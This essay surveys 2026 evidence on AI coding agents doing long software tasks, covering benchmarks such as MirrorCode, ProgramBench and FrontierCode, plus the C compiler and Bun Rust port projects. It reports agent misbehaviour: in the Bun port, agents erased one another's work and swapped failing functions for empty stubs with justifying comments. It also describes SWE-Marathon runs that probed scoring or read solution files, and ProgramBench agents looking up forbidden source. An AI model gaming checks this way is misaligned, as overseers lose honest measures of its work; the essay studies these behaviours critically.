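Epoch AI's main example is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Gotree still counts as unsolved because the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one that involved an obscure command for editing dates, but few employers would reject the work over that. Both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt gotree to this standard in several languages, for $100 to $400 each time.

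The human figure is much less certain than the AI one. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast recorded before the release, MirrorCode's developer Tom Adamczewski said that the human times were guesses and that his team had no data on them. For another program, which has about 16,000 lines and converts a simple text format into web pages, he estimated several weeks but called that "extremely speculative". Epoch AI may have put more thought into the published range for gotree, but it still words the range as a belief.

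With a 40-hour week, 2 to 17 weeks is 80 to 680 hours, so Opus 4.7 was between 6 and 49 times as fast as a person. The estimate is too wide to be much use for measuring speed, but it is good enough to show that the task is long. Even if the low end were four times too high, gotree would take a person 20 hours, well beyond the 12-hour horizon that METR had measured for Opus 4.6.

### Why mistakes don't add up

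Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who saw some of these results before their release, offers an explanation in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering). An agent can write a large set of tests and then spend a very long time improving its program against them. It still gets confused and makes bad decisions, but a failing test usually reveals the problem, and the agent tries again. On other kinds of work, the same agent makes similar mistakes without noticing them.

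The effect on a long project can be enormous. A project of 500 steps, each with a 1% risk of error, has almost no chance of success if every mistake is fatal. If tests catch 90% of the mistakes and the agent repairs them, only one step in a thousand leaves lasting damage, and the chance of finishing is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%. If tests catch 99%, it is 95%. In general, catching a share c of the mistakes multiplies the length of project that the agent can finish half the time by

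1 / (1 − c)

This factor grows without limit as c approaches 1. Greenblatt similarly argues that an agent good enough at noticing and fixing its errors has no maximum task length, and that each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the last.

MirrorCode suits this way of working even better than most programming does. The agent starts with about two thirds of the tests, and it can create as many more as it needs by running the original program on new inputs to get the correct outputs. Adamczewski, too, thinks agents can keep going for so long because such a precise specification lets them measure their progress. Greenblatt adds that AI companies can also train models more effectively on tasks that a computer can score.

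He estimated that the 50% time horizon on easily checked tasks that need few new ideas was about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, and thought that well over 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected about 4 times. In the simple model above, a factor of 20 would mean that tests catch 95% of mistakes. The estimate also fits gotree, because 20 times Opus 4.6's 12 hours is six working weeks, which is within Epoch AI's range, but that range is so wide that this is weak support.

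Greenblatt estimated that the horizon for ordinary tasks inside AI companies is a half or a third of the one on METR's suite. If both estimates are right, an agent can handle easily checked projects 40 to 60 times as long as the ordinary AI-company tasks it can handle. He says that systems running many processes at once and programs that depend heavily on clever algorithms are harder to build by trial and error, even with good tests.

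### ProgramBench and the same task under harsher conditions

A month before MirrorCode's release, a very similar benchmark seemed to show the opposite. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Meta, gave nine models 200 programs to rebuild from a runnable copy and documentation. No model fully solved any of them. The best model, Opus 4.7, which later led MirrorCode, passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs.

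Program size can't explain the difference, because the models also failed on the smaller programs in ProgramBench. ProgramBench includes very large programs such as the video tool FFmpeg and the interpreter for the PHP language, but the median program has 8,635 lines, about half as many as gotree, and the smallest has 212.

The specification is probably a large part of it. All of ProgramBench's tests are hidden, and according to *SpecFirst* (2026), the documentation consists of a README file and a manual page. Those may describe nearly everything a small utility does, but they can only sketch what FFmpeg does. Yang and colleagues reply that the agent can discover any behaviour the tests cover by running the original program, and their audit found no test of an undocumented command or option. That is a fair point, but the AI system that wrote the tests could read the source code, so it knew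 which odd cases to look for, while the agent has to guess.

The budgets differ too. ProgramBench allows six hours and 1,000 steps, and Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program, compared with $251 on gotree. But the limits rarely mattered in the original study, because the agents chose to stop in 98.1% of the runs. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all of its code in one go and submitted it after about 16 calls to the model, whereas Greenblatt describes a cycle of testing and repair. A MirrorCode agent can see which visible tests it is failing, but a ProgramBench agent has to find its errors without them. Greenblatt found in his own large projects that agents tend to decide too early that they are finished.

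A tighter time limit can ruin the result. In October, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial coding agents on 50 of the ProgramBench tasks for *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*. Each agent had about 40 minutes per task, and none solved any. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, used nearly all of its time and passed under 2% of the tests. In one run, Kimi Code, a Chinese competitor, divided a program for processing biological sequences among 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them to report. It ran out of time before it could combine their work, and the result passed 92 of 440 tests.

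Scores have risen considerably since May. Vals AI's *ProgramBench* (2026), a leaderboard that keeps the original limits of six hours and 1,000 steps, had these results on 19 November:

| Model | Fully solved, of 200 | At least 95% of tests passed | Average share of tests passed | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 38 | 127 | 87.8% | $46.82 | 2 h 5 min |
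| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 130 | 87.0% | $42.66 | 2 h 24 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 100 | 85.4% | $11.57 | 27 min |

SpecFirst's breakdown of the benchmark has only 28 easy programs, so at least ten of the 38 that Fable 5.2 solved were medium or hard. The limits are the same as in May, so the gain comes from the models, but part of it may be persistence. Fable 5.2 spends about 12 times as much per program as Opus 4.7 did in the original study. Astra passes nearly as many tests as Fable on average, but it stops after less than half an hour and fully solves fewer than a third as many programs. The last few per cent of the tests seem to take most of the work, as they often do for human programmers.

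Passing the tests doesn't make the code good. Yang and colleagues found that solutions passing at least 75% of the tests had a median of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 in the originals. Most put everything into one to three files. Shorter code can be better, but some of these programs were shorter because they did less, and nobody had to maintain them afterwards.

### Greenblatt's forecast for the end of 2026

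In the same essay, Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on easily checked tasks that need few new ideas would be years to decades. He expected the 90% horizon to be more like hours or days. With a few weeks left in 2026, the evidence supports his 90% prediction better than his 50% prediction.

MirrorCode can't confirm that a model has a time horizon of years. Epoch AI thinks MirrorCode's hardest programs would take a person weeks to months, so solving them all would show only that the model's horizon is at least that long.

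ProgramBench has bigger programs, and on those the forecast looks too high. If a person's time grows in proportion to the number of lines, the estimate of 2 to 17 weeks for gotree implies one to nine weeks for the median ProgramBench program. Fable 5.2 comes within 5% of a perfect score on 64% of the programs, so its 50% horizon there is probably weeks or a few months on a lenient standard, and shorter on the strict one. But Greenblatt's estimates of the current horizon assumed that the AI could spend about as much as a human would cost, which for weeks of work means thousands of dollars, and Fable 5.2 spent $47. The November scores are therefore a lower bound on what agents can do with such tasks, and a horizon of years is possible but has not been demonstrated.

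The forecast of low reliability has held up well. Agents still fail to reproduce four out of five ProgramBench programs exactly, although they rebuild MirrorCode's smallest programs nearly every time.

### Could the models remember the original code?

All this would mean much less if the models were reciting. MirrorCode's programs are open source, so the models have probably seen the original code in training, and cutting off the internet doesn't remove what they learned there. (It does prevent a cruder kind of copying. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access but forbade cheating, a panel of AI judges flagged 20 to 36% of the tasks for the three stronger models they tested, mostly for looking up the source.)

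Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation doesn't account for most of the results but may have contributed to them. That seems right, because FFmpeg and PHP were among the programs that models came least close to rebuilding in the original ProgramBench study, and models should do best on such famous code if memorisation were enough. But even an inexact memory of the code could help a model, since knowing roughly how the original divides up the work would save it many of the design decisions that the benchmark is supposed to test.

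Requiring the model to write in a different language from the original should make recitation harder. When Yang and colleagues tried this, Opus 4.7 and 4.6 did noticeably worse, as expected if they had been relying on memory, but all three GPT models did better. Yang and colleagues suspect that models are poor at choosing a language and that the rule pushed some of them towards one they handle well. If so, it could equally have pushed the Opus models towards one they handle less well.

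A reader who commented on The Epoch Brief objected more broadly that most of the programs are collections of standard functions with little overall architecture, and that the training data contain plenty of examples of each function. An agent could then succeed by doing many small, familiar jobs one after another. This is plausible for gotree, which has about 40 commands, but less so for pkl, because the parts of a programming language have to work together. Even if the objection is right, the result is still relevant to programmers, because much commercial programming also consists of many small, familiar jobs.

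Epoch AI expects the skills that MirrorCode measures to carry over to programs that no model has seen, which is likely but hard to prove with open-source targets. MirrorCode's way of specifying the task carries over less easily. A company that wants to replace an old system can give an agent the old one to run, as Epoch AI does, but if it wants something new, somebody first has to decide what the right output is.

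## Large projects handed to agents: a C compiler and the port of Bun

The MirrorCode agents could stop once the tests passed, because nobody was going to use their programs. In 2026 two Anthropic employees gave agents larger jobs and wrote detailed accounts of the results. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher, had agents write a C compiler from scratch. Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript runtime Bun, had agents translate it into another programming language, and the translated version now runs on millions of computers. Both accounts come from the company that sells the agents, though outsiders have since checked parts of Sumner's.

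### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write the compiler in Rust, with no internet access and nothing to build on except Rust's standard library. He set the goal of compiling the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and made a few design decisions.

The scaffold was a short loop that started a new session whenever an agent finished one. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system forced the second to pick another. No agent was in charge. Each new session read the notes left by earlier sessions and usually took the next most obvious problem. Carlini also gave some agents ongoing jobs, such as merging duplicate code, criticising the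 design and writing documentation.

He spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He found good compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built well-known open-source programs, and added tests when he saw the agents make new kinds of mistakes. Left to themselves, agents would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he set up stricter automatic checks on every change.

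The agents got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel. With a test suite, each of the 16 agents could work on a different failing test. But the kernel is a single huge program, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' work. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. He wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the problem wasn't in the randomly chosen files. If it didn't, the test recompiled some of them with GCC to narrow down which ones caused the failure. Different agents could then fix bugs in different files.

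In two weeks, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. It can build a working Linux for three processor families, as well as the database SQLite, the video tool FFmpeg and the game *Doom*, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

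The compiler is about six times as long as gotree, the MirrorCode program that Opus 4.7 rebuilt for $251, but it cost 80 times as much. Cost may rise faster than size, though the two projects used different models and scaffolds, and a compiler is probably harder to write. The agents generated 1,400 tokens for every line of the finished program. A line of code usually takes 10 or 20 tokens, so nearly all of the output was reasoning, commands or code that was later removed or replaced.

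Carlini lists these defects:

- The compiler can't produce compact enough code for the first stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. Its version came to over 60 kilobytes, Linux allows 32, and so it calls GCC for that stage.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, and he used GCC's for his demonstration.
- It fails on some projects, so it can't yet replace an ordinary compiler.
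- The programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations switched off.
- The quality of its own code is reasonable but nowhere near an expert's.

He tried hard to have the agents fix several of these but only partly succeeded, because new features and repairs frequently broke something that already worked. He thought the project had nearly reached the limits of the model. The project also needed a lot of human work on tests, which is why the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) includes the word "almost".

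### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and comes with tools for installing, bundling and testing code. It has over 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code depends on it. Anthropic bought the company behind it in December 2025.

Most of Bun was written in Zig, a language in which programmers must free each piece of memory themselves when the program no longer needs it. Forgetting to free memory causes a leak, and freeing the same memory twice can cause a crash. Bun had many such bugs. Rust frees most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that porting Bun's 535,496 lines by hand would have taken three engineers who already knew the code a year, with no new features or bug fixes in the meantime. Sumner says the team would never have done the port that way.

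Instead he tried a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He didn't ask for a redesign. The agents were to translate the program file by file and keep its structure, so the old code had already settled most of the design. The work went as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
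2. Agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448. One agent wrote the Rust version of a file, two more looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections.
3. None of the new code worked at first. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, up to 64 of them working at once.
4. They got Bun's commands running and then worked through its tests. In two days on the test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.
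5. When every test passed on all six platforms, Sumner checked that none had been skipped, tried the program himself and merged the new code into the project.

This took 11 days and about 50 workflows, which are scripts that coordinate many agents. At Anthropic's public prices it would have cost about $165,000. Sumner was the only engineer supervising, and he spent most of the 11 days reading the workflows' output and checking for problems.

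Two minutes into the full translation, agents started running version-control commands that hid or erased one another's unfinished work. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. In such cases he had Claude change the workflow's instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. For example, he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify.

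Bun's existing tests made this way of working possible. There are about 60,000, and a full run on Linux makes nearly 1.4 million checks. They are written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they worked on the Rust version without translation. As a second check, the reviewing agents saw only the proposed change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. They once caught new code that gave a library some memory to close later and then freed that memory immediately, a mistake the Rust compiler had accepted. Sumner also compared a lot of the old and new code himself, but he could hardly have read all of the million lines that the port added.

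### What went wrong after the merge

Sumner merged the port on 14 May. By 8 July the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, things that had worked before the port and no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line both checked a condition and registered a file with Bun's development server. Zig ran the line in every version of the program, but Rust drops the equivalent line from the version that users get, so live reloading broke in some projects while the developers' own test version kept working. Another regression came from a placeholder in the port that cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects.

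In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, asks why anyone should trust these tests to catch errors in a million lines of unreviewed code when they had missed so many in the old version. Kelley had fallen out with Sumner long before, but he admits that he hadn't thought AI could complete the port. All 19 regressions got past the tests, which supports his criticism. However, the Rust compiler now rejects many of the memory errors that the tests used to miss. This protection is incomplete because about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler permits riskier operations.

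Outside evidence suggests that the port did what Sumner wanted. Prisma, a company that hosts databases and applications, ran the same script on both versions. The old version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version's stayed below about 118 megabytes for 4,096 rounds. In July, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun in his copy of Claude Code, so Anthropic had shipped the port to its customers, though Sumner says barely anyone noticed.

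The stable release took much longer than the port. Sumner had announced it for 7 July, but it came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Shortly before the release, Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* listed the missed dates and noted that over 5,000 proposed changes were waiting for a decision, compared with 441 for React, another popular JavaScript project. In the previous month, Bun's bot had made 15,800 changes to the code and Sumner 790. The agents were apparently proposing changes faster than anyone could decide which to accept.

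It is hard to tell how much of the later repair work the port caused. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announces fixes for over 2,900 issues, but it covers everything since version 1.3.0, which predates the port. Bun fixed another 202 issues in version 1.4.1 and 166 in October's 1.4.3. Version 1.4.3 also added a second port, of Microsoft's checker for TypeScript code. This port passes all 51,210 official conformance checks, but Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, concedes part of Kelley's point by writing that such tests aren't enough for so complex a program. His team therefore deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects and compared the resulting error messages with those from Microsoft's version.

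OpenNET's *Представлены Buz и Cruller, форки JavaScript-платформы Bun, продолжающие развитие на языке Zig* describes two forks, Buz and Cruller, that continue developing the Zig version of Bun. Buz's developer opposes the use of AI but plans to use it to clean up the roughly 600,000 lines he inherited, because he thinks doing so by hand is unrealistic.

The port probably saved well over half the labour of porting by hand, provided that Sumner's estimate of a year for three engineers is right. That estimate comes to about 750 working days, nearly 70 times the 11 days Sumner spent supervising the port. This comparison overstates the saving because it leaves out the 14 weeks before the stable release. Five people signed the release announcement, and if all five had spent those weeks only repairing the port, the total would be about 360 days, or half of the estimate for doing it by hand. The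 true saving is probably larger because they also added many features in that time, and a port by hand would have needed repairs too.

### Greenblatt's two undisclosed projects

Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, ran two projects that he considers even larger, at 3 to 30 years of work for one person. He thinks his agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One result beats or nearly beats a commercial program in some respects, but it has bugs and lacks some features. The other is impressive but mostly worse than the best free program of its kind. He hasn't revealed what the programs are, so nobody can check this. If his estimates are right, the agents completed roughly 1% to a third of the work, which is far from replacing the people who built the originals.

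Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to pursue, which metrics to use and which infrastructure to build on, and he has reused much of it for other tasks. The code was low quality, although he has since found ways to improve it. The agents often chose the wrong thing to work on next. He had to remind them of the priorities, tell them to keep going and ask them to tidy up, even though his instructions already covered this. He thinks 15 minutes of human advice a day would help a lot, because many of the mistakes are obvious to someone who barely knows the project, but he found the agents rather poor at using advice.

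### Who did what

| | C compiler | Port of Bun | Greenblatt's projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | Carlini | Sumner | Greenblatt |
| Who supplied the tests | Carlini, from existing suites, GCC and his own scripts | The Bun team, before the port began | Greenblatt chose the metrics; his method has agents write tests |
| Who wrote and repaired the code | Agents | Agents | Agents |
| Who corrected course | Carlini, by changing the tests and scaffold | Sumner, by changing the workflows | Greenblatt's scaffold, with reminders from him |
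| Who answers for the result | Nobody relies on it | Sumner and his team | Nobody outside has seen it |

Agents wrote and debugged the code and, in Bun's case, did most of the line-by-line review. People still chose the goal and decided what counted as correct, and Sumner alone judged when the port was good enough to merge. Each project was therefore augmentation overall, but of an unusual kind in which one person directed as many as 64 agents and wrote almost none of the code.

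None of the three men ran the same agents without supervision for comparison, so we can't measure how much the human contributed, but the interventions suggest that it was a lot. Without them, 16 agents might have gone on overwriting one another's fixes for the same kernel bug, and Bun might have ended up full of empty functions. This supports the claim that a programmer with AI beats AI alone, at least for the models of early 2026. But each intervention was brief, and once somebody has found a fix, it can go into the scaffold for every later project, as Greenblatt's guidance did, so supervisors will keep their advantage only if new projects keep going wrong in new ways.

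The person responsible for the result is harder to replace. Carlini, who used to break into companies' software to find its weaknesses, is uneasy about programmers releasing code they have never verified themselves. He writes that when tests pass, it is easy to assume the job is done, but it rarely is.

### Could agents do this without something to copy?

The agents in both projects had existing solutions to work from, which a sceptic could say makes the results less impressive. There are decades of C compilers to learn from, and the agents could use GCC to check what a program should do. The agents that ported Bun had the whole program in another language. The programmer Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, thinks this objection undersells the achievement. He argues that AI can keep refining a very complex program until it works, if you can build a system for verifying the result and give proper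 direction. That may be true, but building that system and giving direction made up most of what Carlini and Sumner did, and the Bun port also relied on years of earlier work on its tests.

A lot of paid programming has something to copy. Companies have plenty of old systems that they would like to move to a newer language. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the agents' compiler and was generally impressed. According to Willison's summary of the review in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Lattner thinks AI is taking over rewrites and translation, a large category of engineering work, while design and stewardship become more important.

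But few of those systems are as well prepared as Bun was. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely writes that to repeat the port, a company would need a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and the willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. A company without good tests could compare the new system's behaviour with the old one's, as Carlini did with GCC, but someone would have to work out how. The port also didn't replace three engineers, because Bun would never have assigned them to it. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the same kinds of bug forever.

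Greenblatt also gave his agents tasks with no existing program to copy. One was to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised heavily. Progress was easy to measure, so the agents had the fast feedback that helps them so much on other work. Yet they made only as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a bit over a week, compared with months' worth on the software projects. Fast feedback was evidently not enough, because the agents were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which ones to spend time on, and mostly made small adjustments.

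Greenblatt had somewhat better results with small AI safety projects, where success is harder to check. On relatively straightforward ones, the agents completed pieces that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. Their main weakness was judgment. They made questionable choices and mistook bad results for good ones. He often made up for this by having them do the work far more thoroughly than it warranted. He made these attempts in early 2026 with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and newer models may do better.

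## Extending and maintaining software over many changes

Late in Carlini's compiler project, new features kept breaking old ones. Programmers who maintain software for years face this problem constantly. An agent that rebuilds a program, as in MirrorCode, has a fixed target and starts with no existing code. A maintainer has to work within someone else's design and keep everything working for current users, without knowing what the next request will be. Even a change that does what the customer asked for can make the next change harder.

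In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to add a function for printing warnings to a C++ project and to use it everywhere the program printed one. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of multi-line warnings and sent the other lines straight to the error output. Users see the same text either way, so a test of the output wouldn't catch the difference. But if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will still go to the screen. One shortcut like this takes a few minutes to fix, but a program with thousands of them becomes slow and risky to change.

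### Upgrading a program to its next version

*RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can do the work between two releases of an existing program. It uses 115 version upgrades from 17 open-source projects in five programming languages. The agent gets the old version and a roadmap of new features, typically five, and has two hours to add them. The roadmap specifies details such as default values and error behaviour, but not how to write the code. Each feature has its own hidden tests. The official upgrades changed a median of 3,700 lines across 51 files.

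Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the thirteen models on RoadmapBench, completing 39.1% of the upgrades in full. Opus 4.6 completed 32.2%, GPT-5.4 29.6% and the weakest model 5.2%. Opus 4.7 usually completed at least part of an upgrade, and it delivered 69% of the features when weighted by complexity. Models like these score over 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 bug reports from Python projects, where the official fix is only about 33 lines long.

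The attempts were short. Opus 4.7 generated an average of 44,000 tokens per upgrade, or about 12 tokens per line of the median official change, which is barely enough to write the code once. Carlini's agents generated 1,400 tokens per line. The RoadmapBench agents also couldn't see the tests, so they had little indication that they weren't finished. More persistent agents might do much better.

Newer models have been tested on a harder version of this work. *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 changes to 29 large systems, which average 2.4 million lines of code. For each change, the agent gets the proposal that the project's community wrote before anyone implemented it. The proposal is about 5,000 words long and explains the aim and the broad design, but rarely names the parts of the code that need to change. Claude Opus 5 completed 14% of the changes, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed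 at most 5%.

Agents often failed because they didn't find all the places that needed changing. When Peng, Wu and colleagues gave three agents a list of the relevant files and a specification of the interfaces, both derived from the human solution, their success rates rose by 16 to 22 percentage points. An experienced maintainer already knows much of this, so they might help an agent a lot by pointing it to the right files. Even with the file list and specification, the best agent completed only 34% of the changes.

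With Claude Code as its scaffold, Opus 5 also failed 27% of the tests for features that had worked before it started. The share of features it broke may be smaller, because a single error that stops a system from compiling can make thousands of tests fail at once.

Working longer didn't help much here. In Claude Code, Opus 5 stopped after an average of 58 minutes, although it had six hours. In another scaffold it worked for about three hours, cost nearly three times as much and completed the same 14%. Extra time may not help an agent much if it has overlooked some of the files it needs to change.

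### Projects that would take an expert weeks

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set agents 20 longer tasks, estimated to take a human expert 40 to 400 hours each. Most involve building new software or porting existing software, such as cloning the chat program Slack or translating Kubernetes, which manages large groups of servers, into Rust. They are therefore only indirect evidence about maintenance, though they require many parts to work together. Agents had two to ten hours, depending on the task, and used an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt.

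Each of the 13 combinations of model and scaffold solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. The newest Claude model tested was Opus 4.8, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Many agents failed to check their work properly, declared a task impossible or stopped too early. Greenblatt also saw agents stop too early in his own projects.

In 13.8% of the runs, the agent tried to exploit the scoring or its environment instead of doing the task as intended. Desai and colleagues found these cases by having an AI judge check each run for steps such as probing the scoring program, reading a solution file or drafting a way round the checks. The figure includes failed attempts. Before accepting each task, they had used an agent to look for loopholes and closed the ones it found. Few companies test their software checks that carefully, so the same behaviour could succeed more often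 at work.

### Are long tasks harder than the steps that make them up?

Agents can score low on a long task without having any special difficulty with length, because small chances of error compound. An agent that gets each of 20 independent steps right 95% of the time will get all of them right only 36% of the time.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose using such a calculation as a baseline. The tester runs the agent on each step separately, starting from a point at which all the earlier steps are correct, and multiplies the success rates to get an expected rate for the whole task. The same agent then does the whole task in one go. The "horizon residual" compares the two rates:

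Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

If an agent succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time, it should complete all four 41% of the time. If it actually does so 10% of the time, the residual Γ is about 1.41, so it succeeds only a quarter as often as expected from its performance on the separate repairs. A residual of zero means the task is no harder than its steps. The residual can also be negative, for instance when an agent notices an early mistake and goes back to fix it.

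The success rates have to come from the same task, because averages across tasks can mislead. On RoadmapBench, Opus 4.7 delivered 69% of the features, and an upgrade typically has five. Raising 69% to the fifth power gives an expected success rate of 16%, but the model completed 39% of the upgrades. This is probably because it got everything right on the easier upgrades and much less right on the harder ones.

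*Benchmarking the Residual* is a position paper with no experiments of its own, and it identifies no published study that carries out the full comparison. But two of the studies it reviews compare agents that start each step from correct code with agents that build on their own work:

- ChainSWE has 100 chains of bugs from 54 projects. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when all the earlier fixes were correct, but only 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes.
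- SWE-Milestone has 98 development milestones from seven projects. Agents scored about 80% or higher when they started each milestone from the official code. The best score was 38% when they had to keep building on what they had written.

Later steps get harder when agents build on their own work. The ChainSWE chains average only three bugs, so the effect appears after one or two changes. Nearly half of the failures on later bugs were on bugs the same systems could fix when starting from correct code.

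ChainSWE replaced the agent's earlier changes with correct ones but kept each bug's place in the chain, so the agent's own earlier code is the most likely cause of the drop. It's less clear what was wrong with that code. Some fixes may have been badly structured, and others may have failed, leaving faults in code that the next fix depended on.

SlopCodeBench, by Orlanski and colleagues, measures code structure more directly by having agents repeatedly extend their own solutions. According to Peng, Lyu and colleagues, no agent completed any of its 36 problems. The code's structure eroded in 77% of runs, and the code became more verbose in 75.5%. These results are good evidence of decay, but SlopCodeBench has no matching runs that start from clean code, so it can't show how many failures the decay caused.

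Memory could be part of the problem too. On SWE-Marathon, all 71 runs that used compaction failed, while 8.9% of the others succeeded. If compaction made no difference, the chance of all 71 failing would be about 1 in 700. However, agents use compaction when a run gets long, and a run may be long because the agent is already struggling. MirrorCode's agents also used compaction and still rebuilt large programs, so it doesn't always prevent success.

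The ChainSWE figures suggest that a human reviewer who corrected every change before the agent started the next one would raise the agent's success rate from 36.5% to 58.9%. Real reviewers would miss some errors, so the improvement would be smaller. A second agent might also catch some of the errors a human reviewer would, for much less money, and the figures don't show how many would still need a person.

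### Would a maintainer accept the code?

The benchmarks above mostly score code by running it. METR (2026) asked software maintainers to judge it instead. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five AI models. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and METR didn't tell them which patches were by humans and which were by AI.

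The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though all of them were already part of the software. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests still weren't good enough to accept. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke existing code or didn't fix the bug properly.

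The comparison with humans is unfair to the AI because the human patches had already been through review, whereas the models had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems and doesn't claim to have found a basic limit on what the models can do. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers not to mind if a patch lacked new tests, which they would normally require. The patches were also small, averaging about 17 changed lines in the human versions, so the models had little opportunity to damage a project's design.

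FrontierCode is designed to measure the same thing without asking a maintainer to read every patch. Its developer, Cognition, sells a coding agent called Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and the criteria for scoring them, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are "blockers", and a maintainer would refuse any patch that failed one. Blockers cover incorrect behaviour as well as faults such as changing files unrelated to the task. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero. Any other patch gets a score based on all the criteria it meets, including style and readability. Ordinary tests check the behaviour, while a language model judges most of the more subjective qualities.

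When FrontierCode came out in June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. By September, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.4% and GPT-6 Astra 53.3%, according to Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche : Claude Opus 5.5 ou GPT-6, lequel est le meilleur ?* Cognition had revised the benchmark in the meantime, so better models may not explain the whole gain.

As Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains, 54% is the average score, not the share of patches that a maintainer would accept, and Cognition separately reports the share that pass. That share must be at least as high as the average, because failures count as zero and no patch can score more than 100%. The two leading models therefore each cleared every blocker in at least 53% of their attempts. Human programmers probably wouldn't reach 100% either, if METR's 68% is any guide.

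In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria. The official solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than before, in somewhat larger projects. Every model's score fell:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
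| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The two leaders lost about 10 points and the others about 20, so models that looked nearly equal on the smaller tasks scored very differently. In its work on Devin, Cognition has also found that models struggle to work out what the user wants, respect unstated constraints and anticipate the long-term effects of a change. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate these weaknesses, though it does have a reason to promote a benchmark that makes them look important.

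### Faulty tasks and remembered answers

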